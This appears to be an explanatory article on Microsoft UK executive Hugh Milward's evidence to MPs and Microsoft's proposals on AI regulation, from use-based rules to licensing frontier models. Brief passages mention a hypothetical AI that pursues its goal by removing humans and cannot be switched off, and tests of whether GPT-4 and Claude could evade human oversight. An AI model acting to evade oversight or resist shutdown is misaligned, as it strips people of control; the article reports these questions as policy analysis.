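# Hugh Milward and Microsoft on UK AI regulation, 2023 to 2026

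## Milward's role and the UK's approach to AI regulation

Hugh Milward leads corporate, external and legal affairs for Microsoft in the United Kingdom and speaks for the company to ministers and members of Parliament (MPs). He answered MPs' questions about artificial intelligence (AI) at a House of Commons committee in February 2023 and at two more hearings in 2026. In 2023 he argued that the law should govern what people use AI for, not the technology itself.

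In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper (a formal policy statement that often comes before legislation) that left AI to existing regulators. That November the government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Labour took office in 2024, promised a law on the most powerful AI models, and then delayed it.

### Milward's job

Milward took charge of Microsoft's UK legal and corporate affairs in 2016. In *60 seconds with Hugh Milward*, a Microsoft interview dated 4 May that year, he described a team that negotiated contracts with major customers, helped firms with privacy and security questions, and worked with policymakers. He also ran the company's philanthropy and corporate responsibility programmes. He had previously worked for McDonald's and Starbucks, and was the first person without a legal background to hold the post. He said he would focus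 on how government and society were responding to Microsoft and use their views to adjust the business.

The Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of a hearing on 22 February 2023, lists Milward as general manager for corporate, external and legal affairs. The MP chairing the hearing also introduced him as chair of the Tech Council of the CBI (Confederation of British Industry), which lobbies for business across the economy. In 2026 he gave the Business and Trade Committee a more senior title, vice-president of corporate affairs, on 10 February (*Oral evidence*, 2026) and again on 14 April.

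Milward's work seems to have changed less than his title. The Stack, a technology news site, reported in April 2026 that he led corporate, external and legal affairs in the UK, much the same brief as in 2016. According to a profile from BritishAmerican Business, a transatlantic trade group on whose board he sits, he is also on Microsoft's UK management board, and his work includes helping organisations overcome legal and regulatory hurdles to adopting technology. He knows the subject well, but in his evidence to MPs he gives Microsoft's position, and part of his job is to make the company's products easier to adopt.

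### How the white paper was meant to work

On 29 March 2023, five weeks after Milward's first appearance, the technology secretary Michelle Donelan presented the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament. Ministers recognised that many existing laws already applied to AI. Equality law forbids discrimination by a person or a program, and data protection, product safety and consumer law cover some AI products. But AI cuts across regulators' remits, and businesses had complained that the patchwork of rules left them unsure which ones they had to follow. The government therefore chose to give existing regulators a common set of principles rather than pass a general AI law.

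There were five:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life, and the organisations behind them should keep assessing the risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI and how the system reaches its decisions, in as much detail as the risk warrants.
- **Fairness.** AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
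- **Accountability and governance.** It should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its supply and use.
- **Contestability and redress.** People should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

The fifth principle is weaker than it sounds, because the government added that its initial approach would create no new rights or new routes to redress. Regulators would have to point people to existing routes.

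One heading in the white paper reads "Regulating the use – not the technology", which is almost exactly Milward's position. The UK government declined to assign risk levels to whole sectors or technologies. It said that some uses of AI in critical infrastructure, such as spotting superficial scratches on machinery, carry little risk. It also said that a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. Regulators would judge risk case by case and also weigh the benefits lost by not using AI where it could help.

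The UK government would issue the principles without statutory force. Each regulator would decide which ones mattered in its field and apply them with its existing powers, mainly by issuing guidance. Regulators with overlapping remits would write guidance together. In its press notice of the same day, *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, the government said it expected practical guidance and tools such as risk assessment templates within 12 months.

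A central team, at first inside government, would coordinate this approach. It would monitor whether the framework was working, keep a register of AI risks across the economy, scan for new ones and look for conflicts in how regulators interpreted the principles. It would also help innovators navigate the rules, educate businesses and the public, and track how the UK's approach fitted with those of other countries. Ministers decided against a new AI regulator because they thought it would add complexity and clash with the existing expert bodies. If a serious risk fell outside every regulator's remit, the central team was to propose a remedy, such as changing a regulator's remit.

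Some regulators had told the government that they lacked the statutory basis to apply the principles at all. Ministers therefore expected to legislate later, "when parliamentary time allows", to require regulators to have due regard to the principles. A regulator would have had to show that it had taken the principles into account, but it could still have concluded that its sector needed no action. This requirement was the firmest step in the plan, and it would have placed no new duty directly on companies. The government also reserved the right to drop the idea if monitoring showed that the voluntary version worked.

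There were good reasons to start this way. A medicines regulator knows more about diagnostic software than a new AI office would, and guidance is quicker to revise than a statute. The plan's weak point was regulators' capacity to carry it out. The government's own research had found that many were short of technical expertise in AI and of people who could work across regulatory boundaries, and the government was asking them to do more without extending any regulator's remit.

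### An AI tool in lending

If a bank buys an AI tool to score loan applicants and the developer trained it on incomplete or biased data, the bank may end up offering people different terms because of their race or gender. The government included a version of this case in its list of hypothetical harms. The case raises the question of which regulators would act.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, would look at how the bank treats its customers. In a March 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Treasury minister Lord Livermore said that mortgage brokers must already follow FCA rules, including its Consumer Duty, and that regulated firms must already manage technology-related risks to consumers. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, so it would ask whether the bank had handled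 applicants' personal data fairly and whether a machine had made the decision alone. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) would consider discrimination under the Equality Act 2010.

Under the white paper, these bodies would ideally give consistent guidance. The UK government imagined an insurer that had delayed an AI product because it could not work out which rules applied. Joint guidance from the ICO, the EHRC, the FCA and others would settle the question, perhaps with template risk assessments and technical standards for reducing bias. Our bank would get the same help. The consumer group Which? later told the FCA that such coordination was essential in retail finance and should include the competition regulator.

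The approach works well so far, because the bank is answerable for a discriminatory decision whatever software it bought, and the rule does not go out of date when the software changes. But a rejected applicant who wants to know why she was turned down cannot enforce the white paper's principle of explainability, because it has no statutory force. Holli Sargeant (2026), a research fellow in law at Cambridge, argues that the applicant's position has since got worse, because the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act removed a critical protection just as credit algorithms were becoming more complex. Sargeant proposes a right to reasons for any adverse credit decision, whatever technology the lender used. Such a right is itself a rule about use, so use-based regulation can close the gap, but only if Parliament legislates, which the white paper put off.

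A second gap arises when the scoring tool runs on another company's large language model and the flaw is in that model. The bank may be unable to find the flaw, and the FCA may have no authority over the model's developer. The UK government wrote that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one could quickly affect every product built on it. But it would not yet say who should be liable. Ministers reasoned that placing too much liability on businesses that only use AI could deter them from adopting it, and that placing too much on developers would hamper innovation.

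Lending is also one of the easier cases, since finance has its own strong regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, found areas where no existing regulator had clear overall oversight, according to Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. Legal analysis by the data rights agency AWO found that data protection and equality law often failed to protect people in those areas or give them effective redress. They often had to go to court, which is slow and expensive.

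### Rules on uses and rules on models

The two gaps in the lending case correspond to two kinds of law. **Use-case regulation** governs what people use an AI system for, whoever built it and however it works. A ban on discriminatory lending is one example. **Model regulation** governs the AI model itself or its developer. It might require testing before release, disclosure of how the developer trained the model, or official permission before training or deploying a model (licensing).

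The argument for model regulation is strongest for **frontier models**, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Few companies make them and many products depend on them, so checking the model itself could catch a fault that hundreds of separate users would miss. Donelan objected in her foreword to the white paper that the risk depends on the task. Using a chatbot to summarise a long article is very different from using the same technology to give medical advice, and a single rule for the model could easily be too strict for summaries and too loose for medical advice.

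Regulating the use of AI also puts most of the burden on the banks, hospitals and employers that deploy it, while regulating models puts the burden on developers. Microsoft had a direct interest in which approach the UK took, because by early 2023 it had made a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

The white paper clearly favoured regulating the use of AI over regulating models, but it left open one possible exception. In a case study on large language models, the UK government suggested that it could monitor the computing power used to train them, possibly through "statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". This would have been a mild form of model regulation. Ministers judged specific action on large language models premature and consulted on measuring computing power.

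The AI Security Institute (**AISI**), founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the UK's main public body for testing advanced AI models. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government's 2024 consultation response, which shares the white paper's title, calls it the first government-backed organisation of its kind. AISI is not a regulator, and the technology trade body CCIA (2026) lists working with it on pre-release tests as a form of voluntary collaboration.

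The European Union chose to legislate, and its AI Act entered into force in August 2024. As the European Commission explains, the Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, and places strict duties on high-risk uses. Credit scoring that can deny someone a loan counts as high-risk, so our bank's tool would need risk assessment, good-quality data, activity logs and human oversight, although lawmakers have postponed those duties to 2 December 2027. Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and developers whose models may pose systemic risks must assess and reduce them. Most of the EU's high-risk list consists of uses, so it is not quite accurate to say, as people sometimes do, that the UK regulates uses and the EU regulates technology. The EU differs from the UK in putting its rules into statute and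 adding a layer for models.

### Microsoft's response on publication day

Clare Barclay, then chief executive of Microsoft UK, gave Microsoft's public reaction, rather than Milward. The UK government added her statement to the press notice of 29 March 2023 in an update later that day. Barclay said that AI would define the coming decades and that the UK needed an environment that encouraged innovation while ensuring "an ethical and responsible approach". She ended by saying, "We welcome the UK's commitment to being at the forefront of progress."

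Barclay's comment was warm but committed Microsoft to very little. She did not mention the five principles, the reliance on existing regulators or the possible later duty, and she took no position on whether the law should address uses or models. Others in the same notice were more definite. Lila Ibrahim of the AI company DeepMind said the "context-driven approach" would help regulation keep pace with the technology. Rashik Parmar, chief executive of BCS, the professional body for computing, said it was right to regulate the risk of use and not the technology itself. Sue Daley of the trade association techUK supported the plan but said the government must now build up regulators' capacity and expertise.

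A government press notice is a poor source on a company's reservations, because ministers publish the quotations that help them launch a policy. Barclay's words show that Microsoft was content to appear among the white paper's supporters. Milward's answers to MPs five weeks earlier are a better source on the company's reasoning about what the law should cover.

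## February 2023: regulate the use, not the technology

Milward gave evidence to the Science and Technology Committee on 22 February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The committee had opened its inquiry into the governance of AI the previous October. It heard him alongside Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation team, and Adrian Joseph, chief data and AI officer at the telecoms group BT. Ministers had not yet published the white paper, but they had signalled their approach in a policy paper in July 2022.

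When asked about political bias in ChatGPT, Milward said Microsoft would look at regulating the use case and not the AI itself (question 103 in the transcript). He repeated the point in answer to questions 119, 120, 129 and 140.

### The case for regulating use

Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, asked whether Milward worried about Microsoft's products helping to repress the Uyghurs in western China (Q120). Milward said he did, "without a doubt". He then argued that the same facial recognition technology could find a cancer in a scan, a missing child, a military target or a citizen a regime wanted to round up. Restricting the technology, he argued, would stop the cancer scans along with the surveillance, whereas restricting its use would let a company refuse one customer and still supply another.

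The missing child is a good example, since police looking for a child and a regime looking for a dissident could run the same software on the same cameras. The cancer scan is a poor example. Programs that find tumours and programs that match faces may share methods, but developers train them on different images for different jobs, and a law could ban face matching without affecting cancer diagnosis.

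The answer also did not address Stringer's worry, because UK rules on use would not protect people in Xinjiang. For that, Milward pointed to Microsoft's own contract terms, under which the company decides who may use its products and for what. He said Microsoft had made such decisions but gave no example. A government that wanted the same control would need export restrictions, which limit the supply of a technology.

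Police use of facial recognition in London is a better test of the argument, and the MPs took evidence on it later in the inquiry. According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), the Metropolitan Police had used live facial recognition six times in 2023, with four correct alerts and no false ones. But the National Physical Laboratory had found that accuracy depended on how close a match the operator required, and that the system began to show a bias against black people when this threshold was low. The laboratory's witness believed the police had not been using thresholds that low, but the campaign group Big Brother Watch said they had done so in 2017 and 2018.

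This partly supports Milward's position. The police choose the threshold, so a rule on use could set it at a safe level. But the safe level is known only because the laboratory tested the software, and a regulator of uses would need the same kind of technical evidence.

Stringer asked how worried he should be about AI in China (Q119). Milward replied that the UK has no power over how a Chinese developer builds a model, but can set rules for anyone who uses that model in Britain. He argued that people could then worry less about where the model came from.

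Milward was right about development, but he left out the sale of AI, which a country can regulate as UK law already regulates the safety of toys and medicines made abroad. The inquiry's final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2024), notes that the EU AI Act covers suppliers outside the EU if they place a system on the EU market or if its use affects people there. Milward's argument is stronger for models that anyone can download, because there may be no supplier to hold to account. But UK rules on use would also be hard to enforce against someone overseas who used such a model to defraud people in Britain.

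The third argument was that rules on use last longer than rules on technology. Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP, compared simple algorithms to a Ford Model T and advanced ones to a Bugatti Veyron, and asked whether the witnesses expected the same regulation for both. Milward said that if the UK regulated use, there would be no difference between the two cars, or between them and any faster car invented later (Q140). Gennai had just made a similar point, saying that the law should govern what the car may do and that AI is only how it does it.

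Cars are an awkward comparison for this argument because the law regulates their design as well as their use. Drivers need licences and must obey speed limits, but manufacturers must also show that a new model meets standards for brakes, lights and crash protection before they can sell it, and a faster car may well need better brakes.

Rules on use can also go out of date. Katherine Holden of the trade body techUK told the same inquiry that the EU's draft law was not particularly future-proof because it contained a static list of high-risk applications of AI. A rule against discriminatory lending lasts because it is general, and a general rule about models, such as a duty to test them for dangerous abilities, could last as well. Milward's argument therefore supports broad rules over narrow ones, whether they cover uses or models.

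### The EU as a warning

At the end of the session Stephen Metcalfe, another Conservative, asked who abroad the UK should learn from and what one request each witness would make of the government (Q143). Milward said he "would look to the EU for a model of how not to do it". He thought the UK was probably taking the most progressive steps anywhere and "should be doubling down" on its approach. He asked the government to keep the UK from becoming unfriendly to business. He said international investors increasingly saw the UK as a tough regulatory environment, and he did not want the same to happen with AI.

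Milward praised the UK's plans for AI but complained about the country's regulation more generally. The Competition and Markets Authority was then reviewing Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, and two weeks before the hearing it had provisionally found that the deal could harm competition. Milward did not mention the case, and nothing in the transcript shows that he had it in mind.

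Milward had earlier said that the plans under discussion in Brussels would stifle innovation and would not solve the problems lawmakers thought they would (Q134), but he did not name a provision he objected to. The draft law, like the final Act, mostly regulated uses, so much of it was the right kind of law by his own test. In June 2023, executives from 150 businesses made a more precise complaint in an open letter, objecting that the European Parliament's version would heavily regulate foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) "regardless of their use cases". That objection follows from Milward's principle, but he had dismissed the EU's approach as a whole four months earlier.

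Joseph was more careful. He recommended looking at Singapore and at some elements of the EU's approach, and said of the EU elements, "I would not rule them all out in a blanket way" (Q143). He sat on the government's AI Council, which advised ministers, and called the UK's sector-specific approach the right model "for now" (Q140). But he also wanted problems such as bias to be looked at across sectors (Q135).

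Joseph's request to the government was different too. He asked it to let British companies develop their own large language models, saying the UK would otherwise hand control to the big technology companies. Microsoft was one of the companies he meant, so BT's interests differed from Microsoft's. But BT also stood to gain from light regulation, which makes Joseph's openness to parts of the EU law more persuasive. Gennai avoided the EU question and pointed to international bodies such as the OECD and the standards organisation ISO.

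### Design and self-regulation

The best objection to Milward's position, that design matters as well as use, comes from his own evidence. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked whether people must accept that nobody can ever remove bias from AI (Q128). Milward said that AI systems could not correct society's biases but should not amplify them, and that Microsoft considered risk in both the design and the use of a system. On social media, he said, no number of content moderators would solve the problem unless companies also solved it "at the algorithmic level".

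This is hard to reconcile with regulating only how a technology is used. A social media feed that promotes harmful posts does so whatever its users intend, so a law aimed at the people who write the posts would not change the feed.

Butler said that social media companies had promised to regulate themselves and it had not worked, and asked whether there was a case for not allowing organisations to self-regulate (Q129). Milward replied only that with AI the need was to regulate the use rather than the AI itself, which did not answer her question about who should do the regulating. Butler remarked that he had made his point very well, and moved on.

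His answers are consistent if the law governs use and companies govern design through their own principles. He appears to have meant this, since he spoke of applying Microsoft's principles when it builds its systems. But this leaves design to self-regulation, which Butler was questioning.

A better defence, which Milward did not offer, is that rules on use can improve design without any regulator inspecting a model. If the law punishes a bank for discriminatory lending, the bank will demand a fair scoring tool, and its supplier will have to design one. This should often work, though not if the flaw lies in an underlying model that the bank cannot inspect.

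Milward's account of Microsoft's products also shows how much depends on design. When Bell, who was chairing, raised the risk of politically slanted answers, Milward described how the new Bing search engine attached a numbered source to each claim (Q104). He also mentioned a journalist whose long conversation with the chatbot had gone badly wrong, and said Microsoft was concerned and quickly engineered a change (Q101 and Q102). He thought the company could only have learned of the problem by letting people use the product.

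In that case both the fault and the remedy were in the system, and Microsoft decided when to release it, to whom, and how to fix it. Butler asked whether the company made sure its early testers were a diverse group (Q133). Milward said he did not know, and Bell invited him to write to the committee with an answer.

Gennai agreed with Milward on regulating use cases but went further, saying that Google also applied its principles while developing a technology and did not just wait to see how people misused it (Q120). Google's list of applications it would not pursue included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. But these limits were self-imposed, and Google could change them.

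Two academics who spoke after the companies that morning suggested how outsiders might check a design without dictating it. Nigel Shadbolt of Oxford pointed to civil aviation, where software goes through extraordinary testing to show that it performs as expected (Q152), though he did not want every AI system to meet that standard. Wendy Hall of Southampton wanted auditors to test systems in simulated conditions even when nobody could explain how the systems reached their answers. Milward's main fear about regulating the technology directly was that it would freeze development, which neither proposal would do. Both academics broadly supported the UK's approach.

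### Systems that nobody can switch off

Fletcher then asked about AI that did not fit her car analogy (Q141). She described a "long-term planning algorithm", cleverer than people, which might decide that the best way to complete its task was to remove all cows, or all humans, from the planet. She said that we know how to turn off a car, and asked whether people should switch on a system like this only if they knew they could switch it off again. She also asked whether regulators should treat it differently from other AI.

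Milward said he "may not be the best person to answer" a question about long-term planning algorithms. He did not know what one was, and Microsoft was not developing one. But he said it was incredibly important to have principles for how an algorithm operates as well as for how it is used. He thought Parliament should deal with the most common problems while also watching for the most extreme ones and having some mechanism to prevent them. He said turning a system off was "always your option of last resort".

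The question was vague, and Milward was a public policy executive, not an engineer. But the question exposed a limit of use-case regulation, which assumes that a person chooses a purpose and that the law can hold that person responsible. In Fletcher's example, the purpose might be harmless, such as slowing climate change, and the danger would come from how the system pursued it. By the time anyone could enforce a rule on use, it might be too late. The only useful rules would apply to the system's abilities and controls before anyone switched it on. Milward's call for principles on how an algorithm operates is consistent with this, although he did not say whether he wanted them in law.

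The other witnesses' answers were little better. Gennai thought such a system would not get out of control, because humans set its objectives, test it and monitor it. This missed Fletcher's point that a system might follow its objective in a way its designers had not foreseen. Joseph said BT was not building such systems either, but suggested a framework that defined unacceptable risk, and thought Fletcher's example might fall into that category. The EU's draft law also had an "unacceptable risk" category.

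### The Warnock analogy

Milward's fullest description of the law he wanted was an example from medicine. Metcalfe asked what lawmakers should do now to avoid regrets in 50 years' time (Q135), and Milward recommended the work of Mary Warnock, a philosopher who led a commission on human fertilisation and embryology in, he thought, "'89 or thereabouts". He said that her principles had guided the science "without regulating it out of existence" and were still as relevant as they were then, even though nobody could have foreseen some of the later discoveries. He said they had worked because they did not try to solve very specific technological problems. He added that the government should review any AI principles regularly because the field moves fast.

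Milward had the date wrong. Warnock's committee reported in 1984, as the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee later noted. Milward's guess is closer to the date of the resulting law, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, and that law is a problem for his analogy.

Warnock's committee had recommended a statutory body to license fertility treatment and embryo research, and Parliament created one, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. The 1990 Act made it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. It also banned keeping one for more than 14 days. Parliament amended the Act in 2008 but kept that limit.

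Milward was right that the framework lasted and that British embryology survived it. But a statute, a new regulator, criminal penalties and a precise technical limit backed its principles. The controls also apply in the laboratory, long before any patient receives treatment. If AI policy followed Warnock closely, developers would need official permission for some kinds of research. That would be strict regulation of models, closer to the licensing of highly capable models that Microsoft proposed that May than to anything Milward told the MPs in February.

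### What the committee concluded

In their interim report of August 2023, the MPs partly agreed with Milward. They quoted his view that durable principles would put the UK in a good place, and they called relying on sector regulators "a sensible starting point", mainly because new regulators take time to set up. But they thought the white paper's approach was already at risk of falling behind the technology. They asked the government to check whether any regulators needed new powers, and said the UK might need stronger central coordination than ministers had planned.

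The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also used Milward's comparisons with social media and Warnock, but drew a more urgent lesson from them. Social media had spread before governments took serious steps against its harms, whereas the regulation of embryology after Warnock had been more successful. The MPs therefore wanted a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next session of Parliament, with at least the due-regard duty that ministers had put off.

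Milward wanted the UK to avoid the EU's example, whereas they feared that if the UK passed no new law for three years, the EU AI Act could become the standard that everyone followed. Commenting on AI leaders who were calling for new rules, they also warned that companies with an advantage sometimes use regulation to defend it against newcomers. Milward had not called for new rules in February.

By May 2024 ministers had declined to introduce a bill before the general election. In its final report the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee accepted a wait-and-see approach, but said the next government should be ready to legislate if existing powers and voluntary commitments proved insufficient. It asked ministers to say what would trigger a law, and suggested measures of the technology rather than its use, such as a model's performance and the computing power used to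 train it.

The MPs quoted Milward's line about the EU again, alongside similar worries from a trade body and France's President Macron. They agreed that the EU's approach had downsides, and noted criticism that it was top-down and prescriptive. But they also found fault with the American approach, which relied on voluntary commitments from developers, and said the UK should apply useful lessons from abroad. On this they were closer to Joseph than to Milward.

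The committee wanted to go further on design than Milward had proposed. It recommended that organisations should have to submit AI systems to independent testing before deploying them, and that both developers and deployers should have to report on what they had done about bias. It also said that developers, deployers and intermediaries should all face consequences if they used AI to inflict harm. Milward could find some support in the committee's view that certain models will never be fully explainable, and that regulators should concentrate on checking their outputs. On Fletcher's question, the MPs concluded that existential risk might not be an immediate concern and that policy should focus mainly on the present, but that the government should not ignore the risk.

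The committee's sharpest criticism was of regulators' funding. Use-case regulation depends on sector regulators, and the government had offered them £10 million to prepare for AI. Split equally among the 14 regulators that ministers had asked to publish plans, this would give each about £714,000. The MPs calculated that each share was roughly 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover, and called the £10 million "clearly insufficient".

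## Microsoft's call for licensing and the Bletchley summit, 2023 to 2024

Three months after Milward told MPs to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology, Microsoft asked governments to license the most powerful AI models. It made the proposal in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, a global policy paper of 25 May 2023 with a foreword by the company's president, Brad Smith.

### A different rule for each layer

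Microsoft still favoured regulating applications, the products people use, by use case. Like the white paper, it used lending as an example. A bank could not escape discrimination law by telling a judge that "a machine made me do it". Microsoft concluded that in many areas governments needed to enforce existing law and give their agencies more AI expertise, a position consistent with Milward's in February.

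Microsoft wanted new law requiring companies to hold a licence to develop or deploy the most capable models, and it supported a new regulator to run the scheme. It expected developers to notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities, have internal and external experts test the model before release, and monitor it afterwards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Congress for licensing the week before, and Microsoft endorsed his call.

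The data centres used to train and run these models would need licences too. Operators would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards, and might have to report any customer using enough computing power to train a large model. Microsoft took the idea from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to check who their clients are and watch for suspicious transactions.

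Microsoft wrote that thinking more about the legal issues had made the need for rules at each layer clearer. It said the abilities of the largest models were hard to predict, and that it had sometimes discovered them only through controlled releases to users. It also expected some developers to be careless or malicious. It believed American developers had set themselves high safety standards, but that society should not rely on "good judgment and self-restraint alone". This answers Dawn Butler's question about self-regulation much more clearly than Milward did.

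Deciding which models needed a licence was difficult. Microsoft suggested starting with the computing power used in training, but admitted that this measure was imperfect and would probably not last, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. It wanted to move quickly to a threshold based on what a model can do. Milward had warned MPs that rules about technology go out of date. Microsoft accepted that this rule had the same problem and proposed revising it.

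The paper also called for "safety brakes" in AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as electricity grids and water supplies. Microsoft compared them to the brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated in 1854 by cutting the cable of his own lift. Governments would decide which systems needed brakes, and operators would have to test the brakes regularly. The proposal does not fit neatly on either side of Milward's distinction, because it would apply to systems based on how they are used but would regulate how they are designed.

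Microsoft itself raised a version of the question that Katherine Fletcher had put to Milward, about whether a sufficiently capable system might work around its brakes. It answered that outside experts at the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 and Claude, the leading models of the time, and found them unable to evade human oversight. Microsoft recognised that this was reassuring only about those two models, and gave that as a reason to regulate frontier models before they became more capable.

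### The UK version

Microsoft later adapted the paper for Britain as *Governing AI: A blueprint for the UK*. The document is undated, but Microsoft's UK news archive lists its launch under February 2024, and the launch notice refers to the November 2023 summit as a past event. One passage in the document still calls the summit "upcoming", so Microsoft probably drafted part of it months earlier.

The UK blueprint has the same five points as the global one:

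1. Build on safety frameworks that governments have already led, such as the one from the US standards body NIST, and align them between countries.
2. Require safety brakes in AI systems that control critical infrastructure.
3. Develop a legal framework that follows the layers of the technology.
4. Make AI more transparent, partly by requiring labels on AI-generated audio and video, and give academics and charities better access to AI resources.
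5. Set up partnerships between government and business to deal with the effects of AI on society.

The first and last points would need little or no legislation, but the second and third would need a good deal. Microsoft gave its view of the white paper in the third point.

Microsoft called the white paper's principles a "durable foundation" and welcomed the plan to have sector regulators apply existing law to AI applications. It agreed with ministers that the same AI can have very different effects in different settings. But it also wrote that "attention is required at the other layers", and wanted risk-proportionate obligations on a defined class of highly capable models, as well as obligations on the data centres behind them. In its diagram of the scheme, a licence would let a developer deploy a model only for permitted uses.

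Microsoft was indirectly telling ministers that their framework covered only one of the three layers. For models, the white paper had only suggested monitoring the computing power used to train them. The technology news site ITPro was blunter in its headline, *Microsoft believes the UK can become a "global leader in AI"*, which added that regulation "needs fixing".

The UK version is also vaguer than the global one about who would issue the licences. Its governance chapter suggests that high-risk systems could need new international agencies modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organisation, but it does not repeat the call for a new national regulator. It treats licensing as part of a voluntary code among the G7 countries, which governments would then build into their national systems. Microsoft presented the code as a stopgap until formal rules arrived, which is reasonable, but a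 licence only works if the law stops people from acting without one. Microsoft did not propose a UK bill, a timetable or a body to run the scheme.

### Bletchley and the Safety Institute

Microsoft had proposed licensing to the UK government before the Bletchley summit. Ministers had asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, according to the government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, dates Microsoft's response to 26 October (*2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, 2023). The company presented it the next day in a blog post, *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023).

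In the submission, Microsoft described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with OpenAI. The board reviewed any model that reached a capability level the two companies had agreed on, before the model was first released or used in further products. Staff gave the board documents on the risks they had found and what they had done about them, including outside testing where appropriate. Microsoft then separately reviewed how the model behaved in each product. It had set up the board's procedures in 2021 and used them for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

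The board was therefore already at work when Milward appeared before MPs in February 2023. Microsoft was checking models as well as uses, but under company policy. This fits the most natural reading of his evidence, that the law should govern how AI is used and leave its design to companies. The May blueprint was a major change because Microsoft was now proposing that legal regulation take over some of the work that it and OpenAI had been doing themselves.

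In its account of these reviews, Microsoft did not give the capability levels or say whether the board had ever held a model back, so the public could not judge how strict the board was. The company did publish its own thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberoperations and advanced autonomy in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025).

Microsoft also told the government that it supported "a globally coordinated licensing regime" for developing and deploying highly capable frontier models. Licensed companies and their regulators would regularly exchange information about tests and risks, so that regulators could act quickly. The summit produced a weaker arrangement. According to the chair's statement by the UK government, several countries and the companies developing frontier AI agreed on 2 November to state-led testing of the next generation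 of models before release, partly through AI safety institutes. The participants put off more ambitious policies to later summits in South Korea and France. Under this arrangement, AISI could test a model but could not stop a company from releasing it.

Microsoft's commitments to AISI were general. In the UK blueprint, Microsoft promised to work with the institute and the government on improving safety and security practices, and said it continued to support AISI's efforts. It did not say which models AISI could examine, how long before release, or what would happen if the institute found a serious problem.

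Microsoft made its promise to work with AISI a few weeks after the summit, as part of a much larger announcement that it would spend £2.5 billion on UK data centres over three years, its largest investment in 40 years in the country. It planned to bring more than 20,000 advanced AI chips to Britain by 2026, about twice as many as in the supercomputer it had built in Iowa for OpenAI to develop its GPT models. It also promised to train a million people to work with AI. Computing's *Microsoft to spend £2.5bn on AI computers in UK* reported that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, claimed some of the credit.

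An investment of this size gave ministers a good reason to listen to Microsoft. There is no sign that the company used it to ask for lighter regulation of models, and in public it was asking for stricter regulation. The investment matters to the data centre proposal because Microsoft would have been among the first companies to need a licence and among the best placed to get one.

### Larter's evidence to the Lords

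On 14 November 2023, Owen Larter, Microsoft's director of public policy for responsible AI, explained the licensing proposal to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was studying large language models. Rob Sherman, a policy vice-president at Meta, gave evidence alongside him. Larter called AISI an important step forward and praised the UK for leading an international conversation about regulation (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

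Baroness Harding asked Milward what regulation he wanted for frontier models (Q76), and he set out the same three layers as the May blueprint. He said that to get a licence, developers should have to show they had tested a model thoroughly, dealt with the risks they found and protected the model from theft.

But Larter's proposal was narrower than the global blueprint Microsoft had published in May. He wanted licences for models "beyond the capabilities of today's models", whereas the blueprint had used GPT-4 as an example of the new class of highly capable models that worried the company. Under Larter's version, Microsoft could have kept selling GPT-4 without a licence, so it was supporting a requirement that it would not have to meet yet. One argument for the narrower version is that a new regulator would struggle to license products already in wide use.

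Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, asked whether a company could recall an unsafe model like any other faulty product (Q75). Sherman said it depended on the technology and that the main safeguard was to check a model before release. Stowell asked Larter to add to this only if he had something different to say, and he was content to move on, so the committee got no answer from Microsoft.

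Earlier in the session, Larter had come close to the issue when he said developers should be very careful about open-sourcing the next generation of frontier models, because someone might use them to carry out a cyberattack or to make a biological weapon more easily. A company can cut off access to a model it hosts on its own computers, but it cannot get back copies that others have downloaded. This is a strong reason for checking models before release. It was also convenient for Microsoft, which mostly sold access to OpenAI's closed models, while Meta was giving its own models away.

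### Does licensing protect the biggest companies?

Sherman objected to licensing as soon as Larter had finished describing it. He said companies like Microsoft and Meta could cope with advance approval, but the extra work would be too much for smaller firms and would limit competition. He preferred requiring companies to assess their models against agreed standards and document the results before release. A regulator could check the work later. Harding compared this to auditing, which gives companies a standard way to show that their accounts are accurate without the government approving each one's accounts, and Sherman agreed.

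Meta had its own interests, as Larter's remarks on open-source models suggest, but the objection is serious. Licences take time and money to get, and established companies often help to write the conditions. Sherman's alternative also has a weakness, because the company itself decides whether its model is safe enough to release. If a company releases a dangerous model for download, a regulator who finds the mistake six months later can do very little about it.

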